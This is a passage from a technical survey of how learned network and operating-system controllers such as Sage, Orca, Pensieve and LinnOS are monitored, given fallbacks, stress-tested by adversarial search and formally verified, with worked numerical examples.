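- The policy saves more time than it takes to run.
- The system stays fair and responsive, for instance by never leaving a ready task waiting for more than 100 milliseconds.

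When a property fails, the guardrail can log the circumstances, replace the policy with a fallback, request retraining on new data, or lower the priority of other tasks or even end them. Retraining happens offline, so it cannot stop the immediate harm. Saxena and colleagues criticise SOL for tying its checks to one agent, because several learned policies can together cause problems such as unfair scheduling.

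A kernel developer writes a guardrail as a short declaration with a trigger, a rule and an action. The trigger is a timer or a call to a particular function. A compiler is supposed to turn the declaration into a monitor that runs in the kernel, as an eBPF program or a kernel module. Many rules need measurements from several parts of the kernel, so the monitors read those measurements from a shared store.

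The worked example protects LinnOS, which uses a neural network to predict whether a solid-state drive will answer a request quickly. (It is a classifier and does not use reinforcement learning.) If the prediction is "slow", the system cancels the request and sends it to another drive that holds the same data. The costly error is a false submit, where the model predicts a fast answer and the drive turns out to be slow. The guardrail works as follows:

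1. Once a second, the monitor reads the false-submit rate from the shared store.
2. If the rate is above 5 percent, the monitor sets a flag that turns the model off.
3. LinnOS checks the flag before it uses a prediction, and otherwise follows the default behaviour.

In the test, average latency fell after the guardrail turned the model off. This shows the mechanism can work, but it is only one test, in which the default policy did better than the model.

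Much of the rest was still a plan. The slides for Saxena and colleagues' talk show that LinnOS needed changes to its own code to read the flag and record its errors. They also list smooth compilation into the kernel and low-overhead tracking of system-wide measurements as open research. The property "better than the default" is also hard to check because the default is not handling the same requests, so a monitor would have to estimate how the default would have performed.

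### Guardrails within LDOS

Guardrails is part of LDOS, the Learning Directed Operating System, a project of four American universities with funding from the National Science Foundation. The project plans to train policies offline, load them into a running kernel without a restart, monitor their decisions and retrain the policies that fall short. The team's overview for the operating-systems association SIGOPS, *LDOS*, was online by June 2026. It cites Guardrails but still describes monitors inside the kernel as something the project needs.

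The simplest way to correct a bad policy is to replace it. But according to the same overview, Linux has no general mechanism for swapping policies, so each replacement requires tedious changes to the code. In late November 2026, the four newest papers on the LDOS home page covered memory systems and adversarial tests of network protocols. According to LDOS's *Approach*, the work starts with improvements to Linux, and the team hopes to see the finished system in use in the 2030s and beyond.

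Linux already has a monitor with a fallback for its processor scheduler. A feature called sched_ext lets users load their own scheduler, learned or hand-written, as a set of eBPF programs. The Linux kernel documentation's *Extensible Scheduler Class* explains that the kernel returns every task to the default scheduler if it detects an internal error or a stalled task, or if an operator presses a certain key combination. This protects a machine from a scheduler that breaks, but one that only runs programs more slowly than the default would stay in place.

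### Limiting what the policy may do

Orca builds the heuristic into the controller itself. Cubic computes the window, or amount of data in flight, and the learned policy only rescales it. Saxena and colleagues say this design keeps much of Cubic's predictable behaviour but is specific to congestion control.

Orca limits how much its learned policy can change Cubic's window in each adjustment, but this does not guarantee good behaviour. In the Sussex test with changing bandwidth and delay, Orca did much worse than Cubic alone. Limiting each adjustment does not limit their combined effect. Suppose a path holds 400 packets, and a policy may multiply the window by anything between a quarter and four. Three cuts to a quarter in quick succession leave a window of about 6 packets, less than 2 percent of what the path can carry. Cubic then grows the window, but the next cut can cancel the growth.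 A narrower range would prevent the collapse but leave the policy less room to improve on Cubic.

Another way to limit a policy is to check each action before it takes effect. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSABR*, did this for video over Starlink, where throughput can drop abruptly as satellites move. Their auditor allows a bitrate only if

chunk size / forecast capacity ≤ seconds in the buffer − safety margin

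If the requested bitrate fails this test, the auditor picks the highest one below it that passes, or the lowest available if none does. Requests that pass go through unchanged.

For example, suppose the buffer holds 10 seconds, the margin is 2 seconds and the forecast is 50 megabits per second. A four-second chunk encoded at 120 megabits per second would take 9.6 seconds to arrive, leaving less than the 2-second margin, so the auditor rejects it. At 60 megabits per second the chunk should take 4.8 seconds, and the auditor allows it. But if the link delivers only 20 megabits per second, that chunk takes 12 seconds and the video freezes for 2. Because the auditor can approve a chunk that freezes the video when the forecast is too high, SafeSABR uses a deliberately low estimate of capacity.

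*SafeLink-Agent* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested auditors on the learned bitrate controllers Pensieve, SABR and Comyco. It counted a session as severe if the video froze for more than 10 seconds in total. The table shows the results for an auditor with one fixed rule.

| Controller | Severe sessions without auditor | Severe sessions with auditor | Requests changed | Change in overall quality score |
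|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pensieve | 44.5% | 12.3% | 21.4% | +3.9% |
| SABR | 38.5% | 12.3% | 11.3% | −1.4% |
| Comyco | 34.1% | 11.3% | 8.1% | −2.0% |

The auditor changed a minority of requests and prevented most of the severe sessions, with little loss of quality. For Pensieve, the shorter freezes more than made up for the lower bitrates. But more than a tenth of sessions were still severe, and the tests replayed recorded throughput, which biases the results. REGUARD, by Hè and colleagues, also corrects single actions, using rules based on failures that a search has already found.

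### False alarms and late alarms

A sensitive detector can be worse than no detector. In an invented example, a learned controller scores 5 points more than the fallback in familiar sessions and 50 points less in the 5 percent of sessions that are unfamiliar.

| Detector (invented example) | Familiar sessions lost to false alarms | Unfamiliar sessions missed | Average gain over the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
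| None | 0% | 100% | 2.3 |
| Moderate | 10% | 20% | 3.8 |
| Very sensitive | 60% | 5% | 1.8 |

The very sensitive detector catches nearly all the bad sessions but loses most of the benefit in the good ones. An operator who cares mainly about the worst sessions might still choose it.

A fallback controller may have to take over often. In *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026), a study of electricity networks, a conventional optimiser replaces the learned policy when an ensemble's uncertainty is high. At one setting, this removed 94 percent of the gap in constraint costs in critical states, but the optimiser had to take over in 75.8 percent of the test episodes.

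Small samples also cause false alarms. If the LinnOS guardrail calculated its error rate each second from only that second's requests, it could turn off a model whose true error rate was an acceptable 3 percent. At 20 requests a second, two errors would exceed the 5 percent limit, and at least two would occur by chance in about 12 percent of seconds. The guardrail would almost certainly turn off the model within a minute. At 10,000 requests a second, it would practically never do so by chance.

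The usual remedy for false warnings is to wait for several warnings in a row, as Rotman and colleagues do. If each ordinary chunk has a 5 percent chance of being flagged as unfamiliar, a session of 240 chunks will almost certainly contain at least one false warning. The chance of three in a row at any point in the session is only about 3 percent if the errors are independent. In practice, successive checks use mostly the same data, so false warnings tend to cluster and waiting for several helps less.

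Waiting for several warnings before switching to the heuristic also delays the response when the policy really is failing. Suppose a player has 12 seconds of video in its buffer when the link drops to 0.5 megabits per second, and the policy keeps requesting four-second chunks at 1.85 megabits per second. Each chunk takes 14.8 seconds to arrive, so the video freezes for 2.8 seconds during the first chunk and for 10.8 seconds during each of the next two. If the heuristic takes over after one warning, the video has frozen for 2.8 seconds, compared with 24.4 seconds if it takes over after three.

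### What the fallback inherits

In that example the heuristic can still recover, because a chunk at 0.3 megabits per second arrives in 2.4 seconds and the buffer starts to fill. Other fallbacks take over in a state they handle badly, as when Cubic starts from a tiny window after a collapse. A fallback can also perform worse than the learned controller under the conditions that set off the alarm. In the Sussex test with random packet loss, for example, switching from Sage to BBR would have made performance worse.

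Control engineers use the Simplex architecture to stop bad decisions, with a decision module that chooses between a high-performance controller and a simpler one with known guarantees. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a delivery robot that must stay within a metre of its path. The researchers compute the region of attraction, the set of states from which the simpler controller is sure to stabilise the robot, and remove any states that break the safety limit. The decision module predicts the state that the learned controller's next action would lead to, and switches to the simpler controller if that state is outside the remaining region.

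The method needs a good model of the system. A robot's movements follow known equations, but a sender observes only part of the network's state. Even with a model, the exact region is hard to compute. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes a common shortcut, which is to use a fixed ellipsoid inside the region instead. Checking whether a state lies in the ellipsoid takes little computation, but for nonlinear systems the ellipsoid leaves out many safe states, so it causes more false alarms.

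### Switching back

In the traditional Simplex design, the fallback keeps control permanently once it takes over. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, noted that little work had been done on returning control to the learned controller. Rotman and colleagues give no rule for it, and the LinnOS guardrail has none. A permanent switch is safe if the fallback is sound, but a single false alarm then ends any further benefit from learning.

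Returning control to the learned controller too readily can cause rapid switching. Suppose a detector switches to the fallback when an uncertainty score exceeds 0.80 and back when it doesn't. If the score is 0.78, 0.82, 0.79, 0.83, 0.77 and 0.81 over six steps, the system changes controller at every step after the first. Viewers would see the picture quality jump up and down. Jäger and colleagues warn that rapid switching can make a system unstable even if each controller is stable on its own.

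Hysteresis prevents this by using one threshold for switching to the fallback and another for switching back. If the learned controller regains control only when the score falls below 0.50, the same sequence causes one switch. The fallback used during live training of the load balancer worked this way, keeping control until all queues were empty.

A minimum dwell time achieves something similar with a clock. In Jäger and colleagues' rule, the learned controller acts only if

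its predicted next state is in the safe region, and t ≥ t_switch + T_d

where t_switch is the time at which the fallback took over and T_d is the minimum dwell time. This gives the fallback time to settle the system. The rule never delays a switch to the fallback, only the return. A longer dwell time makes each false alarm more expensive, because the system stays with the weaker controller for longer.

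Both remedies need a signal that remains meaningful while the fallback is in control. A throughput detector can keep running during that time, but the false-submit rate cannot show whether LinnOS has recovered once the model is off, unless the model keeps making predictions that the system does not act on.

The fallback may also remove the warning sign without fixing its cause. For example, a cautious heuristic refills a video buffer, the buffer check passes, and the learned policy returns and drains the buffer again. A dwell time, which sets a minimum wait between switches, only slows this cycle. Saxena and colleagues foresee a related problem when several guardrails run in one kernel, because repairing one property can break another and the system then alternates between the two violations.

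## How can the worst cases be found before deployment?

A runtime safeguard works better when engineers already know which conditions make a policy fail. Benchmarks rarely reveal these conditions, because rare failures barely change an average. If a learned controller delivers 2 percent more data than a heuristic in 499 out of 500 sessions and 94 percent less in the other, its average is still 1.8 percent higher. Testing every possible network trace is also infeasible, because five possible bandwidths in each of 20 intervals produce about 95 trillion traces.

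A program could search for the worst trace instead, but if it looked only for the lowest reward, it would mostly find outages, during which no controller could do well. A useful search therefore also needs some measure of the reward that was achievable on each trace.

### Earlier searches

In *Robustifying network protocols with adversarial examples*, Gilad, Jay and colleagues (2019) looked for conditions where a protocol does badly "though good performance is feasible to attain". They used reinforcement learning to generate these conditions in simulation, and compared video and congestion controllers with a model of the best possible result.

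*CC-Fuzz* (Ray and Seshan, 2022) uses a genetic algorithm to search for network traces that make a congestion controller perform badly. It simulates the controller on 500 traces, keeps the most damaging ones, and alters or combines them to make the next 500. Traces score higher when throughput is lower, but every link trace must carry the same total number of packets, which rules out a complete outage. The search found traces on which a simulated BBR stalled permanently. After a timeout, BBR resent packets whose originals were still on their way. It then matched acknowledgements of the originals to the new copies and calculated too low a bandwidth. Enough of these errors in a row pushed the correct estimates out of its memory, and it sent more and more slowly.

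CC-Fuzz could not generate random packet loss. Ray and Seshan proposed favouring traces on which at least a few controllers do well, which is close to searching for traces with high regret.

Ahmed, Sentosa and colleagues (2026), in *AdvNet*, extended the 2019 work to real Linux code. Their search maximises the relative gap between the controller under test and a reference, which can be another controller:

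score = (reference's performance − target's performance) / the larger of the two

Researchers compared each of 17 Linux congestion controllers with every other, using two different weightings of throughput and delay. In each comparison, they searched for a network trace on which the target controller did worse than the reference controller, and they found one in 448 of 544 searches. Every controller had at least one substantial weakness, so the problem affects hand-written rules as well as learned ones.

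Ahmed and colleagues also found that the highest score is often partly due to chance. Emulated results vary between runs, so picking the maximum favours traces on which the target happened to perform badly. AdvNet therefore spends the last tenth of its time rerunning the 25 best traces, repeatedly discarding the lower-scoring half.

Hè and colleagues say all three of these tools minimise raw reward, but only CC-Fuzz does. Their own system, REGUARD, adds a comparison with several heuristics at once and a way to turn the failures it finds into repairs.

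### How REGUARD searches

For Sage, the search repeats these steps:

1. An outer program, itself trained by reinforcement learning, picks the link's bandwidth for the next interval, and in some configurations its loss and delay. It must stay within limits set by the operator.
2. An emulator applies these conditions simultaneously to four separate copies of the link, which run Sage, BBR, Cubic and NewReno.
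3. Each controller gets a score of 0.60 × delivery rate + 0.25 × (base RTT / current RTT) − 0.15 × loss, with every quantity scaled to lie between 0 and 1.
4. The outer program's reward is the best heuristic's score minus Sage's.

The whole search is therefore one maximisation inside another:

maximise over feasible traces e: [best heuristic's J on e] − J(Sage; e)

Hè and colleagues applied the same method to Park, their name for a load balancer from the Park collection. The search controls when jobs arrive and how large they are, and the references are three simple rules for picking a server. For Pensieve, the reference is a planner that tries every sequence of bitrates for the next few chunks and knows the bandwidth each chunk will get. No real player knows this in advance, so some of Pensieve's measured regret is unavoidable in practice.

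### What the bound guarantees

REGUARD comes with a mathematical bound on the trace it returns:

regret on the returned trace ≥ worst possible regret − ε − δ

The first error term, ε, measures how far the outer search fell short of the largest gap it could have found with its chosen heuristics. The second, δ, measures how much worse the best of those heuristics performs on the worst trace than the best possible reference policy.

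In an invented example, the controller's true regret on the worst trace is 60 points, and the best heuristic falls 10 points short of the best possible policy there, so the measured gap is 50. If the search ends within 5 points of the largest measurable gap, it returns a trace with a measured gap of at least 45. The true regret on that trace is also at least 45, because measuring against a weaker policy can only understate regret.

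Nobody knows ε or δ for a real controller. Hè and colleagues say that the guarantee is conditional, and they do not claim that reinforcement learning always gets close to the best trace. The measured gap is reliable evidence that the worst case is at least that bad, apart from measurement noise. A small gap is much weaker evidence that the controller is safe, because the search or the heuristics may have been poor.

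### What the search found

| Controller | Average gap on normal traces | Average gap from the best rival search | Average gap from REGUARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sage | 1.7% | 40.7% | 63.8% |
| Park | 0.3% | 7.1% | 43.5% |
| Pensieve (logarithmic scale) | 1.09 | 4.00 | 4.84 |

Hè and colleagues summarise the results as losses of 43 to 64 percent for all three controllers, but their detailed results give percentages only for Park and Sage. They report Pensieve's gap only on a logarithmic scale. On the original scale, it was about seven times the gap that the best rival search found.

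For both Sage and Pensieve, the best competing method was choosing conditions at random from the full allowed range. An operator with no search tool could therefore have found a 40 percent shortfall in Sage by testing it on a much wider range of networks.

The traces also show what each controller does wrong, as with Sage's 94 percent shortfall on a lossy link. On another trace, Sage cut its window from 261 packets to 11 when the bandwidth fell from 150 to 5 megabits per second. A small window is reasonable on a slow link, but Sage was slow to recover. When the bandwidth returned to 150 megabits per second after the longest slow period, Sage took 1.85 seconds to pass 100 packets, while BBR passed 1,000 within 0.95 seconds.

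Park sent 76 percent of jobs to one slow server, compared with 6 percent on normal workloads, even though at least one fast server was idle for 98 percent of its decisions. A rule that assigns each job to the server that would finish it earliest sent most of the same jobs to fast servers.

### Turning failures into rules

REGUARD next compares the controller's decisions with those of the heuristic that did best on the same trace. It marks a state as risky only if the regret for the whole trace is large and the heuristic does better from that state. It labels each risky state "back off" or "push harder", or "abstain" if the direction is unclear.

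A rule-learning program then looks for simple conditions that predict the labels. It expresses them relative to the controller's normal traffic. One of the rules for Sage is, in words:

if loss is among the highest 5 percent of normal values, the round-trip time is in the lowest quarter and the delivery rate is in the lowest tenth, push harder

Heavy loss with a short round-trip time suggests that packets are being lost even though no queue has built up, so slowing down further will not help. When this rule applies, REGUARD raises Sage's action by a small fixed step. For Pensieve, the rules set a range of safe bitrates, and REGUARD picks the one in that range that Pensieve rates highest. If no rule applies, REGUARD leaves the controller's action unchanged. The heuristics do not run in deployment. Checking the rules raised Sage's decision time from 41 percent to about 50 percent of its 10-millisecond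 interval.

In the first round, the rules closed 85 percent of the gap for Pensieve, 80 percent for Sage and 79 percent for Park on separate test traces from the same search. They also slightly reduced the gap on normal traces. The rules for Sage removed at least 90 percent of the gap on traces found by two other search methods, so they did not work only on REGUARD's own examples. The rules for Pensieve transferred less well, removing only 22 percent of the gap on traces from a search tool called Indago.

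Hè and colleagues then repeated the search on the protected controller and learned a new set of rules from all the failures found so far. The average gap the search could find in Sage fell from 63.8 percent to 15.3 percent after one round of rules and 3.8 percent after two. A third round barely changed it. By then, this search with these heuristics could find almost no more failures, though a different search might still find others.

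### Why fine-tuning Sage did worse

Instead of using rules, engineers can train the policy further on the hard traces. Hè and colleagues compared the two approaches using a normalised gap, where lower is better.

| Version of Sage | Gap on normal traces | Gap on REGUARD's traces |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.009 | 0.288 |
| With first-round rules | 0.006 | 0.058 |
| Fine-tuned on REGUARD's traces only | – | 0.201 |
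| Fine-tuned on traces from five search methods | 0.136 | 0.141 |
| Retrained with Genet's curriculum | 0.148 | 0.155 |

Fine-tuning on all five kinds of trace halved the gap on hard traces but made the gap on normal ones 15 times larger. Hè and colleagues attribute this to using the same weights for both kinds of trace.

The choice of fine-tuning data probably made this worse. The five-method mixture contained no normal traces, so nothing in the new data helped preserve the old behaviour. Sage also learns offline, and the new logs recorded its own behaviour on the hard traces, so they would have contained many examples of the failure and few of BBR's better actions. The rules, by contrast, benefited from a direct comparison with the winning heuristic. A fairer test would add BBR's logs and ordinary traffic to the fine-tuning data.

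The results for Park support this explanation. Park learns by trying actions in a simulator, so fine-tuning can discover better actions. Fine-tuning on all five kinds of trace cut its gap on REGUARD's traces from 0.335 to 0.135, while the rules had a gap of 0.091. On the traces from Gilad's method, the fine-tuned version beat the rules.

### What the operator has to supply

REGUARD's certificate depends on which heuristics serve as the reference. If BBR, Cubic and NewReno all fail on some trace, Sage can fail there too with almost no measured regret. Ahmed and colleagues found that when BBR was the target and throughput and delay counted equally, only 6 of the 16 possible references exposed a large weakness. BBR would have seemed fairly robust if tested against any one of the other ten.

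The certificate also covers only the conditions on the operator's list. Hè and colleagues give examples of limits, such as a loss rate of at most 0.01 percent, a maximum bandwidth and a maximum rate of change. The list has to be broad enough to include the conditions the controller will meet, but not so broad that the results fill up with conditions nobody cares about.

The search for Pensieve's worst cases seems to have been too broad. In the most extreme case, the bandwidth was 0.001 megabits per second and Pensieve chose the top bitrate, at which a four-second chunk would take nearly five hours to arrive. The reference planner chose the lowest bitrate, which would still take 20 minutes. With a penalty of 4.3 points per second of freezing, the difference is about 69,000 points of regret, but a viewer would have given up in either case. Searching for high regret excludes outages only if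 the reward stops penalizing further delay once the service is useless.

Even a well-chosen list of conditions doesn't show how often each one occurs, which an operator needs to know to decide whether a failure is worth preventing. The search run on Sage also scored one flow at a time, so it would miss unfair sharing between flows.

### CCLab: attacking learned and ordinary controllers alike

Chen and colleagues built CCLab to compare how well learned and hand-written congestion controllers hold up under deliberately difficult conditions. An adversary trained by reinforcement learning watches the network and interferes while the controller runs, but cannot change the controller's code. It can interfere in two ways:

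- It can falsify one measurement, the minimum round-trip time, by up to 5 or 50 percent. This is a test of sensitivity to bad data, and Chen and colleagues do not present it as a realistic attack.
- It can vary the link's bandwidth. The average change between steps must stay within 48 megabits per second, because without a limit the adversary simply jumped between the lowest and highest values allowed.

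CCLab rules out trivial attacks through its adversary's reward instead of a reference controller. The reward increases as the controller uses less of the link, but includes a penalty when the queueing delay falls below its usual level. Without that penalty, the adversary could push a controller into using less bandwidth in return for shorter queues, which is a trade-off and not clearly a failure.

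When the minimum round-trip time was off by up to 5 percent, only BBR lost more than 1 percentage point of link use. At 50 percent, Canopy lost 3 points, Orca 8, Vegas 11 and BBR 15. A route change can cause a larger error. In the earlier example, the path's base delay rose from 40 to 160 milliseconds, so the remembered minimum was 75 percent too low.

In the bandwidth test, Chen and colleagues measured each controller's loss relative to its own performance on random traces. This loss is not the same as regret, because some of it may have been unavoidable. But they ran all six controllers on each of the six adversarial traces, so each controller can also be compared with the best one on the same trace.

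| Controller | Largest drop from its random-trace average (percentage points) | Largest gap to the best controller on the same trace (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Canopy (learned) | 7 | 8 |
| Orca (learned) | 12 | 10 |
| Illinois | 18 | 11 |
| Cubic | 19 | 15 |
| LP | 30 | 34 |
| Vegas | 17 | 42 |

The learned controllers still perform better, but Orca's advantage over Illinois almost disappears. On the trace designed to hurt Orca, Cubic and Illinois each used about 10 percentage points more of the link's capacity than Orca did, with shorter queues. The gaps for LP and Vegas are large partly because LP is designed to give way to other traffic and Vegas to keep queues short.

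Chen and colleagues found that the learned controllers, Orca and Canopy, changed their windows far more sharply than the heuristics did and followed the bandwidth more closely as a result. The researchers had expected the learned controllers' robustness to come from smoother adjustments.

### Training on the adversary's traces

Retraining Orca with 20 percent hard traces, a method called adversarial training, raised its link use by 6 percentage points on the trace designed to hurt it and cut its queueing delay there from 62 to 58 milliseconds. The retrained Orca used 5 points more of the link on that trace than Canopy, which has robustness built into its training.

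On ordinary synthetic traces, Orca's link use rose by 1 point, but its queueing delay rose from 14 to 21 milliseconds. An operator running video calls might reject that tradeoff. On traces from real mobile networks, both measures barely changed.

Unlike Sage, Orca kept most of its performance on ordinary traces, probably because they still made up 80 percent of its training and because it could try new actions on the hard traces. However, the adversary had generated the test trace against the original Orca, so a new search against the retrained policy could expose different weaknesses, as REGUARD's repeated rounds did.

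### Does Sage withstand packet loss?

Sage failed on a lossy link in the search by Hè and colleagues but withstood random loss in the Sussex tests by Mazilu and colleagues. Much of the difference may come from which version of BBR Sage was compared with. Hè and colleagues cite the original, which does not respond directly to loss, while the Sussex team used version 3, which slows down when losses pass a threshold. Sage could therefore behave the same way in both tests and look much worse against the original.

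The pattern of losses also differed. Losses in the Sussex test were random, whereas the emulator that Hè and colleagues used can concentrate them in short bursts. Bursts look more like the losses from an overflowing queue, so Sage may have learned to respond to them but ignore scattered losses.

Sage's result, "withstood", is also modest, because Sage already used the link poorly in the Sussex tests whenever the bandwidth kept changing. Hè and colleagues similarly found that, after one drop in bandwidth, Sage took 9 seconds to regain half of its earlier window, almost as long as the 10 seconds between changes in the Sussex test. To isolate the effect of loss, researchers could run Sage and both versions of BBR at a constant bandwidth, first with scattered losses and then with bursts at the same average rate.

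## What can be proved about a learned controller?

A search such as REGUARD's can show that a controller fails, but it cannot show that no failures remain. A verifier can do so for one precisely stated property. It takes a trained neural network, a set of inputs and a condition on the output, such as "if delay is low and nothing is lost, do not cut the rate". It either proves that the condition holds for every input in the set or returns a counterexample, an input that violates the condition. On a hard problem, it may run out of time before doing either.

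### A proof by hand

In a hypothetical example, a neural network with two neurons controls a sending rate. Its inputs are the queueing delay d, scaled from 0 (empty queue) to 1 (full queue), and the fraction of packets lost, l.

h₁ = max(0, 1 − 3d − 2l)

h₂ = max(0, 0.5 − d + 2l)

output = h₁ − h₂

A positive output raises the rate and a negative one cuts it. Suppose "low delay" means that d is at most 0.2, and that nothing is lost, so l is 0. The simplest method of proof, interval bounds, computes the lowest and highest values each neuron can take and then combines these extremes.

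| Delay | h₁ | h₂ | Bounds on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.4 to 1 | 0.3 to 0.5 | −0.1 to 0.7 |
| 0 to 0.1 | 0.7 to 1 | 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.4 to 0.7 | 0.3 to 0.4 | 0 to 0.4 |

Over the whole range, the bounds allow an output of −0.1, which would be a cut, so they do not prove the property. But no delay in the range actually produces a cut. The −0.1 comes from combining the lowest h₁, which occurs at a delay of 0.2, with the highest h₂, which occurs at a delay of 0. Splitting the range in half tightens the bounds enough to rule out a cut in both halves, which proves the property. If "low" meant delays up to 0.3, the property would be false, because the output at 0.3 is 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1.

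Other verifiers avoid loose bounds by splitting the problem into cases. Each neuron of this type either passes on its sum or outputs zero, and once the case is fixed for every neuron, the network is a linear formula, which is easy to check. With n neurons there are up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases, although a good verifier can discard many of them at once.

### Small networks and long sessions

That growth rules out verifying very large networks, but Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*, pointed out that learned controllers are usually small. By their count, DeepRM has 20 neurons, Aurora 48 and Pensieve 384, while verifiers of the time could handle tens of thousands at most. Controllers' inputs are also easier to specify, because an engineer can write "low delay" as a range of numbers, whereas nobody can write down the set of all images that contain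 a pedestrian.

Controllers are harder to verify because they act repeatedly. To check t decisions in a row, a verifier needs t linked copies of the neural network, and the worst case grows from 2ⁿ to 2ᵗⁿ combinations. The verifier also needs rules for how the environment may change between decisions. The team's tool, whiRL, uses the sliding window of recent measurements that many controllers receive. After each of Aurora's decisions, the old measurements move back one place and a new one enters. If the rules allow some changes that no real computer network would produce, a proof is still valid, but a counterexample may be impossible in practice.

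### What whiRL proved and refuted

Eliyahu and colleagues had to alter the controllers before they could check them, so their results apply to the altered versions. They retrained Aurora with a different type of neuron, and made Pensieve and DeepRM always take their preferred action instead of choosing partly at random.

| Controller | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | With minimal delay and no loss, it does not stay at one rate forever | No counterexample in up to 10 steps |
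| Aurora | With minimal delay and no loss, it eventually speeds up | False: it can slow to the minimum rate and stay there |
| Aurora | With minimal delay and at least half of packets lost, it slows down at once | False: it can keep its rate |
| Aurora | Under the same heavy loss, it eventually slows down | No counterexample in up to 8 steps, then no answer within 24 hours |
| Pensieve | When chunks arrive quickly, it does not stay at the lowest quality | False for every length tested, from 2 to 8 steps |
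| Pensieve | When chunks arrive slowly and the buffer is nearly empty, it does not keep choosing higher qualities | No counterexample in 2 to 8 steps |
| DeepRM | When the cluster is full, it does not try to start a job | False, for small jobs and for large ones |

For DeepRM, whiRL also proved one property and refuted another. The paper is inconsistent about which one whiRL proved. Its description says that an idle cluster always starts a single large job that is waiting, but the property number it gives is for a property about small jobs on a half-empty cluster.

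Aurora's failure to speed up is the most damaging result, since an uncongested link is the easiest case for a congestion controller. More training would probably not have helped. When the team repeated the checks during training, Aurora satisfied two of its four properties after the first of seven training episodes and never learned the other two. The team suspects that the rewards are the cause, because they punish a few outcomes, such as a frozen video, so heavily that the policy quickly learns to avoid them and may never learn the rest.

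### Choosing the policies that agree

A verifier can also help when nobody knows the right action. In *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains* (2024), Amir, Maayan and colleagues train several policies for the same task, varying only random factors such as the starting weights. They assume that good policies behave similarly on unfamiliar inputs, while bad ones go wrong in different ways.

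For each pair of policies, the verifier finds the largest disagreement over a chosen set of inputs:

α = the smallest number such that distance(N₁(x), N₂(x)) ≤ α for every input x in the set

It finds α by binary search. If the outputs can differ by at most 16, the verifier first looks for an input on which they differ by 8 or more. If there is none, α is below 8 and the next test is at 4; otherwise the next test is at 12. A policy's disagreement score is its average α with all the others. The method discards the quarter of policies with the highest scores, recalculates the scores of the rest and repeats.

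Suppose policies A, B and C differ from one another by at most 2, while D differs from them by 8, 9 and 10. D's score, which is its average difference from the others, is 9. The other policies each score less than 5, so D is removed. Testing on sample inputs could miss a rare input on which D differs from the others, but the verifier covers every input in the set.

Aurora is a natural test because it trains only on synthetic computer networks and then has to work on real ones. The method successfully ranked candidate neural networks by how well they coped with conditions outside their training, both on Aurora and on two standard control tasks and an arithmetic task. It did better than using gradients to search for disagreement or relying on the candidates' own uncertainty.

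However, the assumption behind the method may not hold. Separate training runs may reach different good policies, as Rotman and colleagues suspect happened with Pensieve. Policies can also agree on a mistake. Aurora's reward doesn't account for other people's traffic, so a group of Aurora policies could all agree on taking the whole link.

### Canopy: training towards a property

When a verifier refutes a property, engineers still have to repair the policy. Canopy builds verification into training, starting from Orca. Yang, Saxena and colleagues (2024) described the first version, then called *C3*, and the figures here are from that version.

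The team first added random errors of up to 5 percent to the delay Orca measured, about what ordinary measurement noise might cause. On one synthetic trace, Orca then kept a small window although delays were low, and left much of the link unused. On another trace, it failed without added noise. Cubic proposed a window of more than 100 packets, but Orca's learned policy kept reducing it to less than 50.

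They wrote two properties to prevent this and trained a separate controller for each:

- **Performance:** if recent queueing delays were all in the top quarter of their range, do not enlarge the window, and if they were all in the bottom quarter, do not shrink it.
- **Robustness:** an error of up to 5 percent in the measured delay must not change the window by more than 1 percent.

At each training step, the verifier replaces the measured delay with a range, leaves the other inputs as observed, and computes interval bounds on the new window. It divides the range into five slices, for the same reason that halving helped in the two-neuron example. A plain pass or fail would teach the policy little, because early in training nearly everything fails. The verifier therefore returns a certified score:

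score = part of the output range that the property allows / whole output range

If the property forbids shrinking the window and the bounds allow a change of −10 to +30 packets, the score is 30/40, or 0.75. Training then maximises

(1 − λ) × Orca's reward + λ × score

with λ set to 0.25. The property is thus one more goal in a weighted sum, and the finished policy may still violate it.

The new controller's decisions often failed certification, though less often than Orca's. The team tested both controllers on 22 emulated traces and counted a decision as certified only if all 50 slices passed. The performance property was certified for 50 to 71 percent of the new controller's decisions, depending on the traces and on whether delay was high or low. That was about 2 to 6.5 times Orca's share. The robustness property was certified for 44 to 70 percent, compared with less than 5 percent for Orca.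 Interval bounds are loose, so some uncertified decisions may have satisfied the properties.

Measured behaviour improved too. With 5 percent noise, Orca's link use fell by up to 18 percent and the robust controller's by at most 2 percent. The controller trained for performance reduced 95th-percentile queueing delay by 7 to 38 percent with small buffers and by 29 to 78 percent with large ones. With small buffers it also used slightly more of the link, because it lost fewer packets.

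On highly variable links with large buffers, the controller used 7.5 percent less of the link than Orca, because it speeds up only after the queue has drained, when some capacity has already been wasted. Raising λ to 0.5 reduced delay by another 32 percent but also lowered link use by 8.2 percent. The checks also made training almost five times slower.

During Orca's own training, its reward rose while its certified score for the property fell, so an engineer who followed only the reward would have seen steady progress.

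*Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework* (Yang, Zheng and Chen, 2024) presents Reintrainer, which aims for a full proof. It alternates training with verification until every property holds, and adjusts the reward according to how far the policy is from satisfying the properties. It succeeded on six standard control problems, such as balancing a pole, without losing reward. None of these problems involved a network or a data centre, where conditions are harder to model.

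### Comparing a policy with itself

Many properties are easier to state as a comparison. Nobody can list the right bitrate for every situation, but a higher measured throughput should not lead to a much lower bitrate. Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, check such properties by feeding two copies of a policy slightly different inputs:

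f(π(x), π(x + s)) ≤ c, for every input x in a range and every allowed small change s

The function f measures the unwanted change in the action, such as how many quality levels the bitrate falls, and c is the tolerance. For Pensieve, the diffRL tool lists the pairs of bitrates that would break the rule and uses a verifier to check whether each pair can occur.

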